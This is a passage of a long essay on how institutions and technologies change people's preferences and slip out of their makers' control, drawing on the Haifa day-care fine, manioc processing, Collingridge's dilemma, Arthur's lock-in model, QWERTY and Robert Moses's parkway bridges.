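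Samuel Bowles, an American economist, defines preferences as the attributes of a person that, together with her beliefs and abilities, explain her actions. They include values, habits and addictions as well as tastes. He treats a change in behaviour as a change in preferences when it carries over into other situations. A worker who comes in on time because the factory docks her pay for lateness may have the same preferences as before. If she also starts to despise dinner guests who arrive late, the factory has changed what she values.

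Bowles finds five ways in which markets and other institutions may shape the people who use them. They frame choices, so that people choose differently from the same options if the setting looks like a market. They may replace an interest in the task with an interest in the reward. They affect who deals with whom and for how long, and therefore whether a reputation for honesty is worth having. They set the tasks people spend their days on, and they influence how parents and schools bring up children. In one experiment he cites, from 1965, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed participants' attitudes even to subjects nobody had mentioned to them, such as the individual's place in society. But he admits that for most of the five effects, the evidence would not convince a determined sceptic. He thinks that people acquire most preferences without choosing to, as they acquire an accent.

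If Bowles is right, it is hard to judge an institution by how satisfied people are with it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compares people who stop wanting what they cannot have to the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. A regime may therefore have produced people's contentment with it. This argument can be dangerous, because any reformer can use it to dismiss people who say they are happy. A reformer who uses it should at least have to show how those people's wants arose, and that they would want something else if they could get it.

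### A fine for late parents

A fine looks like an ordinary instrument for a day-care manager who wants parents to collect their children on time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the effect of such a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998.

The centres closed at four o'clock. For four weeks, the economists only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of the fifth week, six centres, which they had picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten minutes late or more. For comparison, the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres went on as before. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explaining why. The figures for individual centres give these averages:

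| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the first, the parents are rational and selfish. Their contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so they had to allow for a serious one, such as the centre expelling their child. The economists model this as a game with two types of manager, a severe one who can expel children and a mild one who can only impose fines. Lateness is worth more to the parents than the fine, and only their uncertainty about the manager restrains them. When she charges 10 shekels, she reveals that she is mild, and the parents still know this after she stops charging.

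In the second explanation, the fine changes what lateness means. A teacher who stays late without extra charge is doing a favour, and parents feel they should not take advantage of it. Once she charges for the extra time, she is selling a service, and parents may buy as much as they like. To explain why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, the economists have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

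Only the second explanation involves a change in preferences, and the study did not test whether these parents also became more willing to impose on their neighbours. Which explanation is right hardly matters to the manager, because she could easily withdraw the fine but could not restore the situation that existed before it.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data, complaining in remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005 that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the design at ten centres, recorded each family separately, and got the managers to agree to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again, mostly among families who had often been late before, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended.

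Fines for lateness sometimes work. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes one that Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, introduced at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the scheme kept a worse penalty in reserve and reminded parents of their duty, both explanations of the Haifa result predict that it would do better, and its success doesn't show which is right. Parents in Asnières were also far more punctual to begin with. About 0.6% of pick-ups there were late, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

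Legal scholars put a version of the story to online respondents in 2020 and found no perverse effect. Respondents said a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would go back to their old ways when it ended. But what people say in a survey may differ from what they do when they arrive late and have to face a teacher.

In *Economic incentives and social preferences* (2011), Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives could either weaken or reinforce people's social motives. Bowles has since proposed that governments combine incentives with moral messages. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2021), Kranton answers that economists will have to study local institutions and social context to make this work. The effects of a fine may therefore be foreseeable, but mainly to people who know the parents being fined.

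### Knowledge that rules leave out

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that much of what people know about their own affairs cannot be put into a plan. In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he separates technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cook can get technical knowledge from a cookery book, but acquires practical knowledge by working alongside somebody who has it. Oakeshott cites a Chinese story about a wheelwright who tells a duke that the book he is reading contains only the dregs of dead men. The wheelwright knows how fast to work the chisel but cannot put it into words, even for his son, so he is still making wheels at seventy.

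A rationalist, in Oakeshott's sense, believes that technique is all there is to know, and so expects a constitution to work wherever people take the document. Oakeshott thought that even Hayek partly shared this attitude. He called *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's attack on planning, "a plan to resist all planning", and thought it belonged to the same style of politics.

Oakeshott applied the point to purposes as well. "Rational Conduct" (1950) discusses the Victorians who designed bloomers for women cyclists. They believed they were asking only which garment suited a bicycle, but shorts would have suited it better. Oakeshott argues that they stopped at bloomers because they were also asking, without noticing it, what an Englishwoman of the time could decently wear. People's stated purpose may be only part of their actual purpose, and they may have inherited the rest. It is then hard to say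 whether a new device has changed their purpose.

Practical knowledge can also be wrong. In 1847 the doctors in one Vienna maternity clinic had the skill that comes from long apprenticeship, but they were carrying infection from the dissecting room to their patients. Ignaz Semmelweis made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, a rule simple enough to write on a notice, which generations of skilled practice had not produced. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June.

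The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed a related idea in *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or medicine. He imagines an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. The adult hopes the child will come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill, and once he does, he defeats himself if he cheats. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to the practice, and he thinks that only people with experience of a practice can judge them. Money and status are external goods, which people can get in other ways.

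MacIntyre adds that taking part in a practice extends people's idea of its purpose. The child who started playing chess to win sweets could not at first have wanted a beautiful endgame, because he did not know such a thing existed. This change in what he wants breaks the condition of a fixed purpose, but it is hard to see who has lost by it. The institutions that support practices are more likely to cause losses. Chess clubs and hospitals need money and standing, and may come to reward these above good chess or good medicine. MacIntyre thinks practices can resist this only as long as enough of their members are honest, just and brave.

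### Benefits that people miss by aiming at them

Elster's *Sour Grapes* also discusses states that are essentially by-products, which come about only while people are aiming at something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and somebody who tries to behave naturally ends up behaving unnaturally. Indirect methods can sometimes help, as reading a dull book may help with sleep.

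Belief is harder to produce by planning. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He advised readers who could not believe at will to act like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. Elster points out that the plan must also make them forget that they followed it, because someone who remembers believing only because of a wager has a reason to doubt the belief.

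A man who joins a church because he has read that churchgoers live longer will get some of the benefits in full, such as company, singing and people who notice when he is ill. But believers at a funeral are consoled by the thought that the dead are with God, and knowing that this belief is healthy would not console anyone. The congregation also has less reason to rely on him, since he would leave if he learned that joining a gym would do more to lengthen his life.

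Governments can make the same mistake. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, was not sure that juries did litigants much good, but was certain that they educated the jurors. Elster replies that jurors learn only because they think they are there to decide a case. If a government kept juries solely to educate adults, and said so, jurors would take the work less seriously and learn less. Juries differ in this way from tools such as hammers, which work whatever their users think of them.

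Elster's argument applies to the people who adopt a custom for its benefits, and much less to their children. Henry IV of France, a Protestant, became a Catholic in 1593, largely to secure his throne. His son Louis XIII was devout enough to dedicate the kingdom to the Virgin Mary. This fits Berger and Luckmann's account, in which people who inherit an institution experience it as a given part of the world.

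### Manioc, caribou and a wheel

Some practices work even though nobody who follows them knows why. The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known example in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of the chapter that contains it.

Manioc, or cassava, is a root crop that grows well in poor soil, and its bitter varieties can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough poison would remain to cause goitre or paralysis years later. A sensible woman who dropped the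 steps that seemed useless would save time and see no harm until her family fell ill.

Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, because the people who follow it cannot easily work out what each step is for. He thinks it can still improve, because people copy neighbours who are healthy and successful. Variations that keep families healthy therefore tend to spread without anyone needing to know which step made the difference. In his view, natural selection has therefore favoured people who often trust the practices they inherit over their own reasoning.

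Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, dispute how much faith the Tukanoans need. The laborious early steps have obvious effects, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The later steps are mostly waiting, but Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, told them that the delay also gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. So the Tukanoans may wait for the taste and texture, although these are not what protects them. Mercier and Morin admit that the custom may have created the preference.

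A reader of Mercier and Morin quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling on a case in which people ate cassava without processing it. Rosling was working in Mozambique in 1981, when the harvest failed and the government paid very high prices for processed cassava. Everyone knew that the roots needed three days of processing, but poor farmers sold all that they had processed, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Some became paralysed. The high price led farmers to break with the custom without anyone having to doubt it.

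Henrich's most surprising case is divination. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou avoid places where they have met hunters, so hunters do best when they choose places unpredictably, which people find difficult. Henrich suggests that the bone may have served as a crude randomiser, and that the hunters might have given it up had they understood this. The second claim is doubtful, because a hunter who knew some game theory could keep the bone or use dice. Divination could therefore still work for someone who did not believe in it, whereas the consolation of the funeral requires belief.

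Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the general claim in Lille, in an experiment published in 2019. They built a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

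Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. Understanding did not improve, as first students averaged 4.60 out of ten on the predictions and fifth students 4.47. Guessing would have scored about 3.3.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Speeds rose at a similar rate. Two factors mattered, how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lay, but most theories were irrelevant or covered only one of them. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

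The French psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle and used longer tests of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding did increase along with speed. Derex and his co-authors have since said that they never thought reasoning played no part, only that improvement need not depend on it. A study of bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, supports a similar view. *Cultural evolution* (2021) takes it to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding", which is compatible with considerable partial understanding.

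Testing a wheel also differs from processing manioc because it gives an exact score within a minute. The students could tell which wheels were faster without knowing why, but the Tukanoans had no such measure of chronic poisoning. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve something they do not understand when they can see the result. It is weaker evidence that a tradition can find a remedy for a harm that nobody can see.

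### Traditions made to order

People can also build traditions on purpose. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects examples. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that an English ironmaster, Thomas Rawlinson, came up with the modern kilt in the 1720s because he wanted something handier than a long belted plaid for his Highland workers. Hobsbawm describes how governments between 1870 and 1914 created many public ceremonies to win the loyalty of new mass electorates. The French Republic, for example, made 14 July its national day in 1880, more than ninety years after the fall of the Bastille.

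These cases limit Elster's argument. A minister who wants loyalty needs other people to feel the emotion that a parade arouses, but he doesn't need to feel it himself. They can feel it sincerely if they don't think of the parade as his instrument. One group can therefore use a tradition as a tool for forming another group.

But ministers had limited power over what people felt. Hobsbawm reports that the German Empire tried to turn its first emperor, William I, into a national founding father. By 1902, with official encouragement, Germans had put up 327 monuments to him. But Bismarck, his chancellor, died in 1898, and within a year 470 towns had decided to build columns to Bismarck. Hobsbawm concludes that invented traditions succeeded mostly where the public was ready for them.

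Ranger's own chapter is about colonial Africa, where British officials wanted to govern through custom and wrote down what they took it to be. Customs that people had been able to bend or argue over became fixed law. Older men then appealed to tradition to defend their power over the young, and men to defend theirs over women. The customs the officials were preserving were partly new, and some Africans were worse off as a result.

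### Customs that do harm

People who defer to practices they do not understand will also defer to cruel ones. According to the University of Notre Dame page, cultural evolution selects for whatever helps a practice survive and spread, which may not be moral, true or pleasant. The page also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that someone who follows a custom without knowing the reasons for it has only a "dead dogma".

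Hayek had two answers. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he wanted moral rules to rest on social pressure rather than law, so that someone willing to put up with disapproval could break one and others could see how it turned out. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he accepted that law that grows up by itself can reach a dead end or favour the class that administered it. He named the law of master and servant, landlord and tenant, and creditor and debtor, and said that legislators should correct such law. The second answer is fair, but it restores much of the role he had denied to deliberate reason.

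MacIntyre thinks a tradition in good order is a long argument about what the tradition is for, so following it doesn't mean deferring to it. A tradition that has to be protected from argument is, in his view, dying or dead. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he adds that a tradition may run into problems it cannot solve by its own standards. Its members may then find that a rival tradition explains the failure better, which can give them good reasons to leave. He also grants that some practices may be evil. His answer is most useful to people who can take part in the argument, and the victims of a custom often can't.

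Chinese foot-binding is a hard test for both of them. It lasted many centuries and crippled girls from early childhood, when they could neither brave disapproval nor argue. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explains that it survived because families expected a daughter with natural feet to find no good husband. Each family had to go on as long as the others did, even if all would have been glad to stop. From the 1870s, missionaries and then Chinese reformers organised associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The reformers could argue from within the Confucian tradition, which tells children to keep the bodies their parents gave them unharmed, though they also cared what foreigners thought of China. According to figures Mackie cites, the practice in one rural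 district south of Beijing went from nearly universal in 1889 to extinct among girls by 1919. The pledges were voluntary, as Hayek would have wanted, but they worked because somebody had understood what kept the custom going and designed a way to end it.

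## How makers lose control as a technology spreads: studies from 1980 to 1994

The reformers who ended foot-binding had centuries of evidence of its effects. People deciding about a new technology have no such record, and if they wait for one, the technology may spread too far to change easily. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

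### Collingridge's dilemma

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge's statement of the dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they know too little about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, control "has become costly and slow".

Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Tarring the roads soon solved that problem. A chemist did not trace the smog over Los Angeles to exhaust fumes until the 1950s, and by then the city had grown up around the car.

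The two halves of Collingridge's dilemma match two of the four conditions of full instrumental control. Early on, people cannot foresee a technology's effects, and later, the controller has lost the power to withdraw it. Either condition could make up for the lack of the other, but each tends to be missing when people need it. A government that could foresee everything would act in time, and one that could easily withdraw a technology at any stage would have little need for foresight, since it could try the technology and stop if it went badly.

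He doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he focused on making mistakes easy to correct. He advised governments to prefer technologies with low fixed costs and short lead times, and many small units to a few enormous ones. Governments would lose some economies of scale but could still change course. His examples of technologies too big to correct included nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated parts, and the space shuttle.

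He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who fear a shortage forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true, and the planners appear to have foreseen demand that they partly caused.

He also worried about the people who do the controlling. Those who understand a technology best often depend on it for their living, and a few of them can dominate a whole field. In the 1930s, the main authority on environmental lead set a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

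Collingridge's dilemma is much sharper for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that regulators can predict a good deal from the start when a new device does harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel, because the underlying chemistry has not changed. Prediction is hardest where the effects depend on how people respond. Even a more efficient car engine leads people to drive more, which can use up as much as a third of the fuel it saves. If the article is right, the dilemma is worst where people and a technology change each other most. Van de Poel adds that the values by which people judge a technology may also change.

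### What a bicycle was for

Some critics complained that Collingridge separated a technology too sharply from the society trying to control it. A 1984 study of the bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker suggests that people may not even agree on what a technology is in its early years.

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed directly to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous, and they showed off on it in the parks. Women in long skirts and older men saw it as a machine they were likely to fall off. Bijker later described this same bicycle as two artefacts, the Macho Machine and the Unsafe Machine.

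The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, developed one for his son's tricycle in the late 1880s. According to Pinch and Bijker, he and its other early supporters meant it to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous. In 1889, riders on air tyres began to win races. People stopped laughing at the tyres, and racers adopted them for speed, which was not their original purpose.

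A low bicycle with a chain and air tyres was both faster and safer than the high-wheeler, so riders who wanted speed and riders who wanted safety no longer needed different machines. Pinch and Bijker date the development of this design from 1879, when the first chain-driven model appeared, to 1898. No maker settled what a bicycle was for during those nineteen years. Women bought few high-wheelers but still influenced the outcome, because manufacturers wanted them as customers.

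The purpose was not fixed for the makers. But a defender of the instrumental view can reply that the users' purposes hardly changed. The young men wanted speed both before and after the air tyre, and they changed their tools when a better one came along. The case shows that control passed from makers to users and rival makers, but it does not show that nobody had control.

The study has other weaknesses. Van de Poel finds it striking that the state of technical knowledge has no independent place in Bijker's model, although a low bicycle could not have gone fast without a good chain. The cycling historian Nick Clayton argued in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary histories. Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that researchers who follow the groups with a say in a design will overlook the people who had none. For example, villagers in the Congo had no say in what a bicycle was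 for, but in the 1890s King Leopold's agents forced them to collect rubber, much of it for tyres.

### Momentum in electric power

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought that social construction described new technologies well but established ones badly. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) compares how electricity came to Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. Hughes uses "power system" to mean the generators and wires together with the utilities, the banks that lend to them, the engineering schools and the regulators.

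Engineers in all three cities worked with much the same physics. In Berlin, one large company supplied most of the city from a few big stations. In Greater London before the First World War, Hughes counted 65 electricity suppliers, 70 generating stations and ten frequencies, because local authorities guarded their independence. Politics had shaped the technology, but when Parliament created a national grid in 1926, engineers had to convert equipment that ran at the wrong frequency, and Britain did not finish standardising until after the Second World War.

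In a 1994 essay, Hughes argued that systems gain "technological momentum" as they grow. He wrote that society mostly shapes a young system, but that the system does more to shape society as it ages. His examples include a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the American government began in 1918 to power the manufacture of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and a cheaper chemical process had replaced the one the dam was meant to power, which left the government with a large dam and no use for it. Congress argued for years over what to do with the dam, considered leasing it to Henry Ford, and in 1933 made it part of the new Tennessee Valley Authority, which was to control floods, improve navigation and sell electricity.

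This looks like another case of reverse adaptation, like NASA's rockets. Yet Congress did choose between quite different futures for the dam, and Hughes chose the word "momentum" because people can turn a heavy moving object if they push hard enough. In Britain, the First World War forced such a turn when shortages made rival suppliers connect their networks. On this account, people gradually lose the power to withdraw from a system as more loans, careers and customers' motors come to depend on it.

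### Arthur's model of lock-in

Hughes worked backwards from systems that had already grown. The economist W. Brian Arthur asked how a market could become locked into one technology when everyone in it was choosing sensibly. He wrote up his answer in 1983, but according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected it over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

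Arthur studies technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. Engineers may learn from experience how to improve the design, or users may gain by having the same thing as everyone else. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes a single choice and keeps to it. R adopters naturally prefer A, and S adopters naturally prefer B. Each new arrival is equally likely to be of either type. If nA and nB people have already adopted A and B, the technologies are worth the following, with figures for a worked example in brackets:

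| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA (10 + 0.5 × nA) | bR + r × nB (8 + 0.5 × nB) |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA (8 + 0.5 × nA) | bS + s × nB (10 + 0.5 × nB) |

An R adopter chooses B over A when B is worth more to her, which happens when nB − nA is greater than (aR − bR)/r. In the example, this threshold is (10 − 8)/0.5, or 4. By the same calculation, an S adopter chooses A over B when A leads by more than 4. If the rival technology leads by exactly 4, the two are worth the same, and we can assume that people stick with their natural preference.

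At first, everyone takes the technology they like best, so the lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives, like the winnings of somebody betting on a fair coin. Sooner or later one technology gets 5 ahead. The market is then locked in, because even people who naturally prefer the other technology choose the leader, which increases its lead and makes it more attractive still.

For a fair coin, the average time to reach a lead of 5 in either direction is 5 × 5, or 25 adoptions. Fewer than one market in a hundred would still be open after 100. Each technology wins half the time, and someone who knew every figure in the table could not predict the winner without also knowing the order in which adopters arrived. Stronger preferences change the odds, but the outcome still depends partly on luck. If A were worth 12 to R adopters at the start, they would keep choosing it until B led by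 9. A would then win about 64% of the time, and B the rest.

The winner also doesn't have to be the better technology. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows that this can happen even when all adopters are alike. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.5. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her, because B never gets the adopters who would improve it. Yet everyone from the seventh person onwards would have been better off if all had chosen B.

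A government that wants to reverse the outcome needs to act early. In the main example, a subsidy of just over 0.5 will persuade the next S adopter to take B when A leads by 5, but the subsidy must be more than 48 when A leads by 100.

Lock-in does not happen if a technology gets worse as more people adopt it, as when builders of hydroelectric plants use up the best sites for dams. Newcomers then favour whichever technology has fallen behind, and the two end up sharing the market equally, whatever the order of arrival. They may also share it if the gains from adoption level off. The adopters in Arthur's model do not look ahead, but he expected foresight to make lock-in more likely, because people would rush to adopt the technology they thought would win.

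The adopters in Arthur's model are rational and well informed, and their natural preferences never change. Two of the four conditions therefore hold throughout, since the purpose stays fixed and the controller stays undiminished. The other two, foreseeable effects and the power to withdraw, fail. So people can collectively lose control of a technology even if it has no effect on their minds. The argument in the first section also requires that technologies change what people want, which Arthur's model does not support.

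### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example of lock-in is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when the typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs that could not jam in this way soon appeared. Some had a keyboard that David considers more sensible, with ten letters in the home row that can spell over 70% of English words.

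QWERTY won anyway. David explains this by touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and was first learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, so each new user on either side made QWERTY cheaper for the rest. Retraining typists was expensive, but moving the keys was easy for manufacturers. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines therefore adapted to typists' habits and began to offer QWERTY.

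David also called QWERTY "the wrong system". August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s. In the 1940s, the US Navy reported that typists' extra speed on Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in production at about 74%.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis checked this, and in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they say they found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version in Reason magazine, describes their search for the Navy's report. No library seemed to have it, and they eventually got it from an organisation of Dvorak supporters in Vermont.

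In the report, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, while another 18 given extra training on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the Navy measured the groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but averaged the QWERTY typists' first four tests and last four, which cut their measured improvement by almost half or more. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. By one account, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

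The federal government ran its own test in 1956 and kept QWERTY. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. Dvorak's supporters have accused the man who ran that test of bias, too. In the early 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman and his colleagues estimated that Dvorak was about 5% faster, which would help a typist but would not make keeping QWERTY a serious mistake.

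This refutes David's claim about the ten days. His account of how the industry settled on one keyboard mostly still holds, because it works just as well if the layouts are equally good. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often limit later ones. They object only to the further claim that markets stay with a worse product when people know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost. They argue that keeping the existing product is not a mistake if switching would cost more than it gained.

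That argument defends markets well but does little to show that people have full control of their technologies. A society that keeps a technology because replacing it would cost too much may be acting rationally, but it can no longer give the technology up at a bearable cost. Japan's electricity supply is a clearer case than the keyboard. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60, and the country is still divided between the two. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, utilities in the west could send only about a gigawatt across the divide, and Tokyo had rolling blackouts. Nobody thinks two frequencies are better than one, but converting half the country would be enormously expensive.

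### Whose control?

Sholes was never sure that QWERTY was the best layout. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he kept inventing others and applied to patent one in 1889, the year before he died. When a maker loses control of an invention, that control may pass to someone else. Sholes had lost control of his, but Remington could still have changed its keys, and few people had yet learned to touch-type.

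In *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay prompted by fears about AI, the engineer Edward Lee emphasizes the question of who "we" are. He finds absurd the idea that billions of people could collectively control anything. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany, which builders copied from one another. Bad boats sank and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee concludes that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it, though they can nudge it. His own example suggests a milder conclusion, because although no single builder designed the Breton boat, a fisherman knew roughly what a new one would do and could go back to the old kind if it leaked.

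People acting together can sometimes change what none of them could change alone. In 1967 the Swedish government could move all drivers to the right side of the road at once, though no driver could safely have switched alone. Similarly, none of Arthur's adopters can undo the lock-in alone, but a public body might convert them all if the gain were worth the expense. Los Angeles, however, could not cheaply give up the car even if all its residents agreed, any more than the council in the first section could withdraw its roads. Only cases like Los Angeles support the claim that nobody has full control, and the bicycle is far from such a case.

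Sometimes the maker gains control at the public's expense. Arthur assumed that nobody owned his two technologies, but a company that owns a locked-in product has customers who can't easily leave. In 1995 an American judge, Stanley Sporkin, refused to approve the government's antitrust settlement with Microsoft, apparently persuaded by a brief that cited lock-in and the story of QWERTY. A higher court overruled him.

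## How devices change their users' purposes: theories from 1980 to 2024

A company that owns a locked-in product has power over its customers. Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a designer may also have power over people who never buy the product. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and he thought technologies could contain them in two ways. Some designs settle a dispute in one side's favour. Other technologies require, or at least suit, a particular kind of authority, whoever owns them. The atom bomb is his clearest example, since even a democracy has to keep it under a strict chain of command.

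### Politics in the design

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at a cost of about $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, and he abandoned them after three years. But unskilled men could operate them, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised a union, and the union collapsed. Winner takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, who thought McCormick had installed the machines to break the union.

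The McCormick case may be evidence that machines aren't neutral, but it also shows that a technology can have politics and still be its owner's instrument. McCormick controlled his machines about as fully as anyone could. His purpose never changed, the machines did what he expected, and he got rid of them once they had served that purpose.

Nobody seems to have planned the social effects of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. It saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine also handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that did not taste as good,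 which is a literal case of reverse adaptation.

### Robert Moses's low bridges

Winner's most famous example is the Long Island parkways that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, laid out from the 1920s. Some of the overpasses had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for a twelve-foot bus. Following Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner says that Moses had them built low to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from his park at Jones Beach.

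The German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked into the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He found that the evidence for Moses's intention consisted of two conversations Caro had decades later, one of them with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro. American parkways did not admit buses or lorries anyway. Joerges knew of one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, and bus companies had won access to it only after a long fight. Other roads also led to the Long Island beaches. Joerges grants that Moses was prejudiced and vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, but concludes that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to.

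In the same journal issue, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable. They said they had thought of publishing it by itself as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", according to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing.

The story has since gained some support. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had long doubted it, measured the bridges in 2017, and Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes his results. Eastbound clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged 2.73 metres, compared with 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on three other parkways of the same period. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. But all four averages are well below the height of Winner's bus, so a bus would have had trouble on the other parkways too, except perhaps under the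 middle of an arch. Cost may also explain the low bridges. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post article, quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design gave this reason for their height.

Moses may well have meant the bridges to exclude people, but the rule against buses already did that. The bridges would have mattered more if the state had ever repealed the rule, because they would still have blocked buses.

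### How a device comes between a person and the world

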